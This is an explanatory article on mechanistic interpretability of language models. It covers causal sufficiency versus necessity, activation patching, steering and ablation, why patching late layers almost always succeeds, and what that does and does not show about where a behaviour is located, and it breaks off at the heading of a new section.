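# Causal sufficiency at a late layer and claims of uniqueness in locating model behaviour

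## What it means to locate a behaviour in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a score to every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations inside such a network, and one of its most common results is a claim about where a behaviour is located. A researcher makes this claim after changing the network's internal state in one place and seeing the output change. The behaviour might be completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", making a verb agree with its subject, or refusing a dangerous request.

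A report that locates a behaviour in one part of a language model can mean that changing that part is enough to produce the behaviour, that the behaviour fails without it, or that no other part would do the same job. These are different claims, and the wording of published work often leaves unclear which one is meant. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The comparison relied on what verbs such as "encodes" conventionally suggest, so some of those claims may reflect only habitually loose wording.

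### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. They add to it, so that after layer ℓ it equals the starting vector h_0 plus everything the layers have contributed so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

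h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The Attn terms come from attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and carry information between token positions. A head can take information only from its own position and earlier ones. The MLP terms come from multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. An MLP expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original size. Each entry of the wide vector is a neuron.

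Everything that enters the residual stream is added to it, so the sum is easy to split into its terms. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both a single head and a single MLP neuron as units that each contribute one term. An experimenter can delete or replace one term and let the rest of the calculation run as usual. The intervention site is the part of the internal state that the experimenter changes, and it can be as small as one neuron or as large as the whole residual stream at some layer and position.

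After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at the last token position determine the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only this position has access to the entire input, since tokens cannot attend to later ones. The last position is therefore a natural place to intervene. A late site, meaning a site at this position in the last few layers, has very little computation left between it and the logits.

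### Putting a number on a behaviour

Researchers need a way to measure whether an intervention succeeded. One common choice is the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for a rival. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The other common choice is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer, refuses, or shows whatever other behaviour is being studied.

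The choice of metric can change the conclusion. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) mostly favour the logit difference because it is continuous and close to linear in the residual stream, so a component's contribution is roughly the same whatever the other components do. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Rates are cruder still, because they don't reflect changes that fail to cross the threshold, and the component that pushes the total over it gets all the credit.

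The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve when a patch simply damages the model. Such damage tends to flatten all the logits, and since the wrong answer usually starts out ahead, flattening shrinks its lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model (the donor) into another (the receiver). In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the receiver prompt is "The Colosseum is in". A successful patch changes the receiver's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

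Steering adds a fixed direction v to the model's internal state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction is often computed by taking the average state over prompts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, with an average, or with a value from some other input.

### Sufficiency and necessity

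A site is sufficient for a behaviour if setting the site to a chosen value produces the behaviour in runs that would otherwise lack it. A site is necessary if removing its contribution stops the behaviour in runs that would otherwise show it.

Tests of sufficiency start from runs in which the behaviour is absent, while tests of necessity start from runs in which it is present, so a result on one kind of run does not establish what would happen on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching, that restoring a behaviour and breaking it are separate experiments and neither result implies the other.

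The computer scientist Judea Pearl put both ideas into the language of probability. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, had courtrooms in mind, where a judge must decide whether it is more probable than not that a defendant's action caused the damage. Let X = 1 mean that the supposed cause is present and Y = 1 that the effect occurs. Write "Y under X=1" for the value Y would take if someone set X to 1 and left everything else to run its course. The probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of necessity (PN) are then:

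PS = P(Y under X=1 is 1, given X=0 and Y=0)

PN = P(Y under X=0 is 0, given X=1 and Y=1)

PS concerns cases with neither cause nor effect, and gives the chance that supplying the cause would have brought the effect about. PN concerns cases with both, and gives the chance that taking the cause away would have prevented the effect. Pearl also defined a third quantity, PNS, the probability that a case responds both ways: effect present when X is set to 1, effect absent when X is set to 0. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, restate the three definitions and the equation that links them:

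PNS = P(X=1, Y=1) × PN + P(X=0, Y=0) × PS

None of the three determines the others. A high PS leaves PN free to be anything from 0 to 1.

The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) can differ widely, as an example from outside interpretability shows. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical simulation of online discussion threads, some with a bot that answers the first uncivil message and some without. Threads escalate to severe harassment 30% of the time without the bot and 8% of the time with it. With the bot's absence as the cause, PN = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73 and PS = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24. The bot would probably have prevented escalation in a thread that escalated without it, but removing the bot from a thread that didn't escalate would usually not have caused escalation.

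Those shortcut formulas need two assumptions. The experimenter must assign the cause independently of whatever else affects the outcome (exogeneity), and the cause must never prevent the effect in some cases while producing it in others (monotonicity). Both are hard to satisfy in ordinary life, where each case happens only once. Goyal and colleagues observe that in a simulation one can run the same case both ways. With a language model, an experimenter can likewise run each prompt once with the site untouched and once with it changed, then count the outcomes. The experimenter must still decide which value of the site counts as X = 1 and which as X = 0, and because real sites hold thousands of numbers, that choice usually affects the result.

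Work on circuits uses the word "sufficient" in another sense, which can cause confusion. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections thought to carry out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues count a circuit as sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone, with everything outside it held at reference values. That is a harder test than patching one site while the rest of the network runs normally. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies subject–verb agreement, gives the two tests different names. It measures a component's sufficiency directly and leaves out "faithfulness", the test that ablates everything else, partly because "everything else" is hard to define for a single component.

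Experiments on single sites usually test sufficiency in the patching sense. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) tests whether a head is sufficient by injecting its output from a retrieval prompt into a control prompt that does not ask for the answer, then checking whether the answer becomes more probable. To test necessity, it removes the head's output from the retrieval prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also relies on patching to call its heads "causally sufficient", and runs separate ablations to test whether they are necessary. The ablations showed that they were, which patching alone could not have shown.

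The other use of "causal sufficiency" is in causal discovery, the attempt to infer cause and effect from data. There, a dataset is causally sufficient when it includes every common cause of its measured variables. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the standard way this fails. An unmeasured variable L drives both Y and Z, and an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency infers a link between Y and Z that does not exist. This property involves no intervention and is not the kind of sufficiency that matters for patching.

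### Four senses of uniqueness

Uniqueness is the claim that no other member of a stated class would do the same job. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a requirement separate from necessity, one that calls for ruling out alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms. Without a stated class, there are no defined alternatives to rule out. In practice, "the" mechanism for a behaviour can mean at least four things.

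- **One direction at a site.** Among all the directions in the residual stream at a given layer, only this one controls the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn against assuming this for refusal, where a direction that steers the model successfully need be neither the only representation of refusal nor a complete one.
- **One component or layer.** Only this head, group of neurons or layer would work as a control site.
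- **One circuit.** Only this set of components and connections carries the behaviour from input to output.
- **One interpretation.** Only this description of what the components compute fits the evidence.

The last of these differs in kind, because two researchers can agree on every component and every measurement and still disagree about what the components compute. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Identifiability means that the evidence narrows the candidates to one explanation, or at least to one such class.

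Authors seldom spell out which sense they intend. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a different paper with the same short title, lists the unstated assumptions behind causal claims from patching. One is that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, which is already a uniqueness claim, taken as a premise. Another is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. Of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined closely, none had a section stating its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The ten papers were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common the omission is.

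A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being the only site where an experimenter could control it. In a chain of three components where each feeds the next, disabling any one stops the behaviour, so all three are necessary and none is the only possible site of control.

### A network with two routes

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates all of these definitions. An input sets two numbers, a1 and a2. The network adds them to get h = a1 + a2, and the behaviour occurs when h − 2 is positive. Here a1 and a2 stand for two attention heads, h for the residual stream at a late layer, and h − 2 for a logit difference. Input A sets (a1, a2) to (3, 3), and input B to (0, 0).

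| Experiment | a1 | a2 | h | Score (h − 2) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, untouched | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | on |
| Input B, untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | off |
| Patch a1 from A into B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | on |
| Zero a1 in A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | on |
| Patch h from A into B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | on |
| Zero h in A | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | off |

By symmetry, a2 gives the same results as a1.

Patching a1 into B switches the behaviour on, so a1 is sufficient. Zeroing a1 in A leaves the behaviour on, because a2 still supplies 3 and the threshold is 2, so a1 is not necessary. Patching h into B switches the behaviour on, and zeroing h in A switches it off, so h is both sufficient and necessary.

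Suppose half of all inputs are like A and half are like B. For a1, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1 and the probability of necessity (PN) is 0. The equation that links these to the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) gives PNS = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. For h, all three probabilities equal 1.

It matters that these numbers come from interventions. A researcher who only observed the network would find a1 at 3 every time the behaviour occurred and at 0 every time it did not. From those frequencies, the shortcut formula gives PN = 1 − 0/1 = 1, when the true value is 0. Exogeneity fails because the input that raises a1 also raises a2, so the formula's result reflects the effect of both. The dataset also lacks causal sufficiency in the causal discovery sense, since the input is an unrecorded common cause of a1 and the output. "Sufficient" has a different meaning in each case, so a1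 can be sufficient for the behaviour even when the data are not causally sufficient.

The measure matters too. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. Measured by the rate of the behaviour on inputs like A, zeroing a1 changes nothing, and its necessity is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Measured by the logit difference, the score falls from 4 to 1, and its necessity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Both figures are correct. Losing a1 uses up most of the model's margin without changing its answer. Any report that a component "is not necessary" should therefore come with its metric attached. (The same ratio for h comes to 1.5, because the score drops below zero, so this is not a quantity to read as a percentage.)

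Raising the threshold from 2 to 4, and changing nothing else, reverses the verdict on a1. Input A now scores 2 and input B scores −4. Patching a1 into B gives 3 − 4 = −1, so the behaviour stays off. Zeroing a1 in A also gives −1, so the behaviour stops. a1 is therefore now necessary but not sufficient. The verdict on h is unchanged, because patching it into B still switches the behaviour on and zeroing it in A still switches the behaviour off. A researcher who tested only h would not learn that the role of an upstream component had changed.

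With the threshold back at 2, h is not the only control site, because a1 and a2 can each switch the behaviour on alone. Many steering directions also work. If we treat the pair (a1, a2) as one two-dimensional site and add a vector (v1, v2) to it on input B, the behaviour appears whenever v1 + v2 exceeds 2. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both meet this condition, even though they are orthogonal. There are also two circuits, one through a1 and one through a2, and on input A either one sustains the behaviour when the other is cut.

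The same evidence can also support more than one interpretation. One researcher might describe the rule as "the behaviour occurs if the total exceeds 2", and another as "the behaviour occurs if either route exceeds 2". Every experiment so far has set each route to 0 or 3, and the two descriptions agree on all of those values. They differ at (1.5, 1.5), where the total is 3 but neither route exceeds 2. Researchers can't distinguish between the two descriptions until they test values like these.

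The late site cannot settle any of this, because the input affects the score only through h. Once an experimenter has overwritten h, the values of a1 and a2 make no difference, so the results of patching and zeroing h depend only on what h was on input A and on input B. A second network could have a1 equal to 6 on input A and 0 on input B, with a2 always 0. In that network a1 alone produces the behaviour, and zeroing it on A stops the behaviour. But h is still 6 on A and 0 on B, so patching h from A into B gives a score of 4 and zeroing h on A gives −2, as in the network with two working routes.

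## What a successful intervention at a late layer shows

Patching the late site gave identical results in the two small networks, so it could not reveal that one had two working routes and the other had only one. Experiments on real language models can have the same problem. How serious it is depends on how much of the internal state the experimenter overwrote and which other runs they compared the result with.

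### The patching test

A patching experiment takes three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe them with the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts:

1. Run the donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the internal values at the chosen site.
2. Run the receiver prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
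3. Run the receiver prompt again. When the calculation reaches the site, overwrite the values there with the stored ones and let every later step run as usual.

In the third run, the layers after the site receive values from both prompts. The values written in at the site come from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the rest come from the Colosseum prompt.

To score the result, let LD be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the patch closes:

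recovery = (LD_patched − LD_receiver) / (LD_donor − LD_receiver)

A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the donor's. Suppose LD is 4 in the donor run, −4 in the receiver run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is 6/8 = 0.75, and the model now answers "Paris". A weaker patch that moved LD from −4 to −1 would score 0.375 and leave the answer at "Rome".

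The result also depends on how the experimenter constructs the receiver prompt. One method swaps the key words for similar ones, as above, and another keeps the words but adds random noise to the vectors that represent them. Zhang and Nanda tried both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. With noise, patching the MLP outputs gave a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was a fifth to a half as high. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words.

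A high recovery score can have uninteresting causes, so careful studies add controls. An experimenter can patch from an unrelated prompt instead of the original donor. If the model still gives the original donor's answer, the donor's content was irrelevant and any disruption would have had the same effect. In steering experiments, the usual control is to push the state the same distance in random directions, to see whether any push of that length changes the answer. Experimenters also repeat the patch at other layers to check that the effect depends on depth.

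These controls all compare the site with a few alternatives that the experimenter expects to fail, so passing them does not show that the site is the only one where the intervention would succeed.

### A board-game example

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) applied the test to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small 28-layer language model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to name the best move on a given tic-tac-toe board. They already knew what information the model's internal states contained, but a model can contain information that it never uses, so they used patching.

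Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards. The boards in each pair have the same player to move and differ only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board has a single best move, and the two best moves differ. The researchers ran the model on one board (the receiver), overwrote the whole residual stream at the answer position with the values from the other board (the donor), and counted how often the model then played the donor board's best move.

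| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No patch | Donor's best move in 10 of 100 pairs |
| Patch from the paired board, layer 25 | Donor's best move in 66 of 100 pairs |
| Patch from an unrelated board | The unrelated board's move in 12 of 100 cases |
| Patch from the paired board, layer 13, 17 or 21 | No change in behaviour |

The patch at layer 25 clearly works. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 66 and 12 (p < 10⁻¹⁴), and 66 is probably close to the maximum. A patch is unlikely to transfer the donor's best move unless the model would have found that move on the donor board, and the model found the best move on only 72 of the 100 receiver boards. If the model does equally well on the donor boards, the recovery is (66 − 10)/(72 − 10) = 0.90.

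The state at the answer position at layer 25 is therefore sufficient to control the move, at least between almost identical boards. The restriction matters because patching in the state from an unrelated board mostly fails to transfer that board's move. Nagar and Tan read the 12 as evidence that the patch transfers the donor's board content and does not merely disrupt the model. That is reasonable, but the result also casts doubt on the idea that the state at layer 25 contains a finished decision, since a finished decision should transfer just as well from an unrelated board. There are at least two possible reasons why it doesn't. Attention heads in the few layers after layer 25 can still take information about the receiver board from earlier positions. The unrelated board's best square may also be occupied on the receiver board, in which case the remaining layers might suppress the move.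 The experiment does not distinguish between these.

The null results at layers 13, 17 and 21 suggest when the decisive information reaches the answer position, somewhere between layers 21 and 25, but not where the model worked out the move. The patch covered only the answer position, while the words describing the board are at earlier positions. Attention heads have to bring that information to the answer position before the model can use it there. If the relevant heads come after layer 21, overwriting the answer position at layer 13 has no effect, because those heads later bring in information about the receiver board.

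Nagar and Tan also ran a steering test. They took the difference between the model's average state when X is to move and its average state when O is to move, and added multiples of it at six layers. The model uses separate sets of numbers for X's moves and O's moves, and its output never switched from one set to the other. Adding random vectors of equal length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so the steering did not fail simply because the added vector was too small. Nagar and Tan report no random-direction control for the patching result.

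The heading over these experiments is "Causal interventions locate the decision in late layers". The word "locate" suggests that the model makes the decision at the late site, though the decision might instead arrive there from elsewhere. It also suggests that no other site would work as well. The experiments establish neither claim, because Nagar and Tan patched no other position and removed nothing at layer 25. Their narrower conclusion, that the turn direction in the middle layers does not by itself drive the move, is better supported.

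Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger relative with the same number of layers. Rana asked the model questions and told it not to give the obvious answer, which it often gave anyway. Rana then took the model's state on the same question without the prohibition and copied it into layers 20 to 27. This raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed, and lowered it by up to 0.15 on prompts where it had disobeyed. The same patch in early layers had no effect. Rana concludes that the late layers "carry" the instruction's effect, which is a more accurate way to describe what patching can establish.

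Both studies found strong effects near the output and none earlier. But we should expect a strong effect near the output in any network, whatever it is doing inside.

### Why patching a complete cut always works

A complete cut is a set of internal variables through which all influence from input to output passes. If an experimenter sets every variable in a complete cut to its value from the donor run, the output will exactly match the donor's.

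Let s be the values in the cut. The network calculates s = f(x) from the prompt x, and then the output y = g(s). Patching sets s to f(x_donor), so for every f and g the output is g(f(x_donor)), which is what the donor run produced.

The only step that needs proof is that y depends only on s. Let S be the cut, and let A consist of the output and every variable that can influence it by a route that avoids S.

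Every value that feeds into a member of A either belongs to S or has its own route to the output that avoids S, and so belongs to A. No part of the prompt can belong to A, because S is a complete cut and every route from the prompt to the output therefore passes through it. So the members of A depend only on S, each other, and the model's fixed weights.

Now calculate the members of A in the order in which the network does. The first depends only on S and the weights, so it takes its donor value. The second depends only on S, the weights and the first, so it takes its donor value too. Continuing in this way, we reach the output, which must also take its donor value. ∎

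The proof does not depend on how the network performs its task. The patch would succeed whether the network looked up the answer, inferred it step by step, or added up many weak hints. This is also why h was such an uninformative site in the two-route network.

In a transformer, the residual stream at all token positions after any one layer is a complete cut. After the last layer, the last position alone is a complete cut for the next token. The model's output is a function of that one vector, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, so a patch there must give full recovery.

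If the donor and receiver prompts have the same number of tokens, patching every position after any one layer gives a recovery of exactly 1. A changed answer is therefore not enough to locate a behaviour in a particular layer, because the same result occurs at every layer.

In the board-game study, patching every position at layer 13 would make the model play whatever it plays on the donor board, so the full state at that layer must contain the information that determines the move. The null result at layer 13 therefore means that the answer position lacks this information, or at least that later layers override whatever is there.

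A few layers before the end, almost every route from the prompt to the output passes through the vector at the last position. The exceptions go through the remaining attention heads, which can still read other positions, and each further layer removes some of these routes. Before the first layer, swapping the last-position vectors of the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts changes nothing, because both prompts end in "in" and the vectors are identical.

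For any such pair of prompts, therefore, a graph of recovery against depth at the last position starts at 0 and ends at 1 whatever the model is doing, so only the shape in between is a finding. For the tic-tac-toe model, the finding is that recovery rises sharply between layers 21 and 25. Some late layer would have a high score regardless.

Patching becomes informative as the patched part shrinks and success stops being guaranteed. The experimenter can patch fewer positions, or a smaller component such as one attention head. They can also patch fewer dimensions of the residual stream. If h_r and h_d are the receiver's and donor's vectors, and P is a projection onto k chosen dimensions, then the patched vector is:

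h_new = h_r + P(h_d − h_r)

The intervention is an ordinary patch when k equals the full width of the residual stream. When k is small, most of the receiver's state stays in place, and a high recovery score shows that the chosen dimensions carry much of the information relevant to the behaviour.

An important exception occurs after the last layer, where a single dimension can carry everything that determines the logit difference, so even a patch to that dimension alone can be certain to succeed.

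### A worked example at the readout

The model's last step is close to linear. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, writes the logit of token i as u_i · h, where h is the final residual stream at the last position and u_i is a fixed vector belonging to that token. The logit difference between a new answer and the old one is then w · h, where w is the new answer's vector minus the old one's. (This leaves out the final normalisation. In its most common form, normalisation rescales h by a positive number and applies fixed weights that w can absorb, so it changes the size of the difference but not its sign.)

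Adding a push δ to h changes the logit difference by exactly w · δ. Suppose h has 4,096 dimensions, w has length 1.5, and the new answer's logit is 3 below the old one's, so w · h = −3. A push flips the answer only if w · δ > 3.

The shortest push that flips the answer is along w. A push of length s in that direction adds 1.5s, so a length just over 2 is enough. Adding any vector at right angles to w leaves w · δ unchanged, so the answer still flips. There are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w, and the experimenter can add any amount of each.

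Pushes that flip the answer can therefore point in very different directions. Two pushes of length 4, tilted 45 degrees to opposite sides of w, each add 1.5 × 4 × 0.707 = 4.24. That is enough to flip the answer, yet the pushes are at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of zero. Two research teams could each find one of them and report it as *the* direction that controls the answer.

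Random directions do much worse. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096 = 1/64. Half the time it is negative, and the push makes the deficit larger. Even when the cosine is +1/64, a push of length L adds only 1.5 × L/64, so the experimenter needs a length of more than 128 to overcome the deficit.

| Push | Length | Change in logit difference | Answer flips? |
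|---|---|---|---|
| Along w | 2.1 | +3.15 | Yes |
| Along w, plus a sideways part of length 50 | 50.04 | +3.15 | Yes |
| 45° from w, to one side | 4 | +4.24 | Yes |
| 45° from w, to the opposite side | 4 | +4.24 | Yes |
| Random direction, cosine 1/64 | 4 | +0.09 | No |
| The same random direction | 129 | +3.02 | Yes |

A random control can't show that the chosen direction is the only one that works. At length 4, every direction within 60 degrees of w flips the answer. But a random push succeeds only if its cosine with w exceeds 1/2, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁵⁰, so the random control will fail every time anyone runs it. The control does show that pushes of length 4 do not flip the answer in general.

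A large ratio between the chosen direction's effect and the average random effect doesn't show that the direction is unique either. In this example, a push along w has about 80 times the average effect of a random push of the same length, and a push 60 degrees away from w still has about 40 times the average. These ratios come from the geometry of high-dimensional space and don't require a special mechanism inside the model.

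The example describes the state after the last layer. At earlier layers, a push perpendicular to w may not stay perpendicular, because later layers can turn it towards w.

Some researchers already discount interventions that succeed easily near the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments that add a direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal state, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The researchers find it unremarkable when a model names the concept after the direction is added in a late layer, because the direction can pass almost straight to the output as a word. They therefore concentrate on whether the model reports the injection at all, since adding the "bread" direction does not obviously favour answering "yes" or "no".

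### Early and late sites in causal tracing

The term "late site" comes from Meng and colleagues, who used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored all the hidden states. Then they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually kept the model from answering correctly. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one hidden state, at one layer and one position, to its stored value. They measured that state's effect as the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

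Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. Meng and colleagues called this region the early site and described it as a new discovery. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which they called the late site and described as "unsurprising".

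The complete-cut argument shows why Meng and colleagues were right to treat the early and late sites differently. The late site is just before the output and is nearly a complete cut, so a strong effect there was almost certain. A strong effect at the early site was less assured, because when they restored one state in layer 15, the other noisy states still fed into later layers and could have prevented the correct answer.

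The evidence for the early site also has a weakness, because it relies on noise. When Zhang and Nanda swapped words instead, they found a weaker peak in the same model at the same token position. The size of the early effect therefore depends partly on the method, but the early site could at least have failed the test.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on masked diffusion models, which start with blanks where the answer should go and fill them in over several steps. These models can use text on both sides of a blank. Park and Jo compared two of them with two ordinary language models of matching size. To make the results comparable, they divided the recovered probability by the probability that the noise had removed. This is the recovery score with probabilities in place of logits.

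All four models had an early site and a late site. The early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models knew with similar confidence. They call the late site "expected because the prediction is read out there", and turn to the early one. (Which layers are best for editing a fact is a separate question, and tracing doesn't settle it.)

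The late site also appears in diffusion models, which suggests that it has little to do with how a model learned its facts. Diffusion models train on a different task from ordinary language models and generate text in a different order, but both have a readout at the answer position, and that is enough to produce a late site.

Attention dominates the late site in all four models, and Meng and colleagues also found that attention matters more than the MLPs at the last token. This fits the tic-tac-toe study, in which attention heads move information to the answer position shortly before the model uses it.

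### How depth changes the effect of an intervention

A second advantage of late interventions is that little computation remains to undo them. Guda's experiments give some idea of how large this advantage is.

Guda splits the residual stream into a narrow part close to the next-token prediction and a remainder of thousands of dimensions. In one experiment, Guda scrambled the remainder by shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length but destroys its direction. Guda did this once per prompt, at the first generated token, in ten models with 84 prompts each. In a gentler experiment, Guda halved the remainder's length without changing its direction.

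| Intervention | Depth | First generated token changes | Output never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble | about 12% | 64.8% | 6.1% |
| Scramble | about 70% | 83.3% | 9.6% |
| Halve | about 12% | 12.4% | 38.8% |
| Halve | about 70% | 28.5% | 47.4% |

Both interventions were more likely to change the next token when applied late in the network. Guda's explanation is that fewer layers remain to absorb a late disturbance. Results varied considerably between models, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points for the early scramble, so the averages are only a rough guide.

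A separate measurement shows absorption more directly. About an eighth of the way through the network, Guda rotated a few prediction-related dimensions, turning that part of the state roughly 100 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 2 degrees of its original direction in eight of the ten models.

The last column of the table complicates this explanation. Late interventions were also slightly more likely to have *no* effect on any of the 64 tokens that Guda generated. If later layers only absorbed disturbances, early interventions should have been more likely to have no effect. Later layers may also amplify disturbances. A late disturbance that doesn't directly affect the readout has few layers left that could make it change the output.

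Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found a much stronger effect of this kind in a study of how models represent numbers. Cacioli trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read from the internal state of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether a number was below 10. The probe was correct every time at all of the main layers Cacioli analysed. Cacioli then pushed the state along the probe's direction while the model compared two numbers to select the larger, and measured the change in the gap between the two options' logits. Ten random directions of equal length served as controls.

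| Layer | Effect of the probe's direction | Average effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Between layer 5 and layer 16, the effect shrank by a factor of about 34, although the probe could still decode the category perfectly. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable structure need not be the layer that causes the behaviour.

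These results come from only one model, and even the effect at layer 5 is small compared with the usual gap of about 8 between the two options. Cacioli also set the length of each push from the weights of that layer's probe, so the pushes were not equally strong at every layer. Weaker pushes should also shrink the effects of random directions, but those fell only about fivefold between layers 5 and 16. Unless random directions are a poor gauge of push strength, most of the decline must have another cause.

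The probe's direction passes the random control at every layer. Even at layer 27, where it has almost no effect on the model's decision, its effect is about 12 times the average for random directions, so passing the control doesn't show that an effect is large enough to matter.

Cacioli's result is consistent with the ease of patching near the output. Patching the whole residual stream at a late layer replaces the entire state, including its component along w. A push in one direction at the last layer affects the answer only to the extent that the direction points along w, and a probe's accuracy doesn't measure that. A probe could read a number's size perfectly from a direction perpendicular to w, yet no push along that direction, however large, would change the answer.

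## Why a sufficient site need not be necessary

Tests of sufficiency and tests of necessity often disagree about the same component, for several quite different reasons.

### Restoring a component and corrupting it

Heimersheim and Nanda call the patching versions of these two tests denoising and noising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising copies a component's value from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising copies the corrupted value into the clean run to see whether the behaviour stops.

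Suppose component C produces the behaviour and takes input from A and B. C may need both inputs (an AND arrangement), or either one may be enough (an OR arrangement).

| Arrangement | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone | Components found one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour stays off, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour stops | Noising finds A, B and C; denoising finds only C |
| OR | Behaviour returns | Behaviour continues, because B is still clean | Denoising finds A, B and C; noising finds only C |

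C passes both tests in both arrangements, as the late site did in the two-route network.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the model needs the head and the neuron as well as both words. Denoising restores the behaviour only at the neuron. The neuron's patched value comes from a clean run, so it already includes the head's effect, even though the head itself isn't patched. Patching a later site brings in the effects of more earlier components.

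Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share to a sum. They prove that noising finds every input to an AND or an ADDER but can miss inputs to an OR, while denoising finds every input to an OR or an ADDER but can miss inputs to an AND. Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to leave out alternative routes. Running both searches helps tell the three arrangements apart. If the searches are equally strict, a connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. If one search is stricter, some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

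The label also depends on the measure. The toy network with two routes adds its inputs, so it is an ADDER when measured by the logit difference. When measured by whether the behaviour occurs, it is an OR if the threshold is 2 and an AND if the threshold is 4. A researcher who records only whether the answer changed could therefore mistake a network that simply adds its inputs for one with a backup.

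### Mackie's analysis of causes

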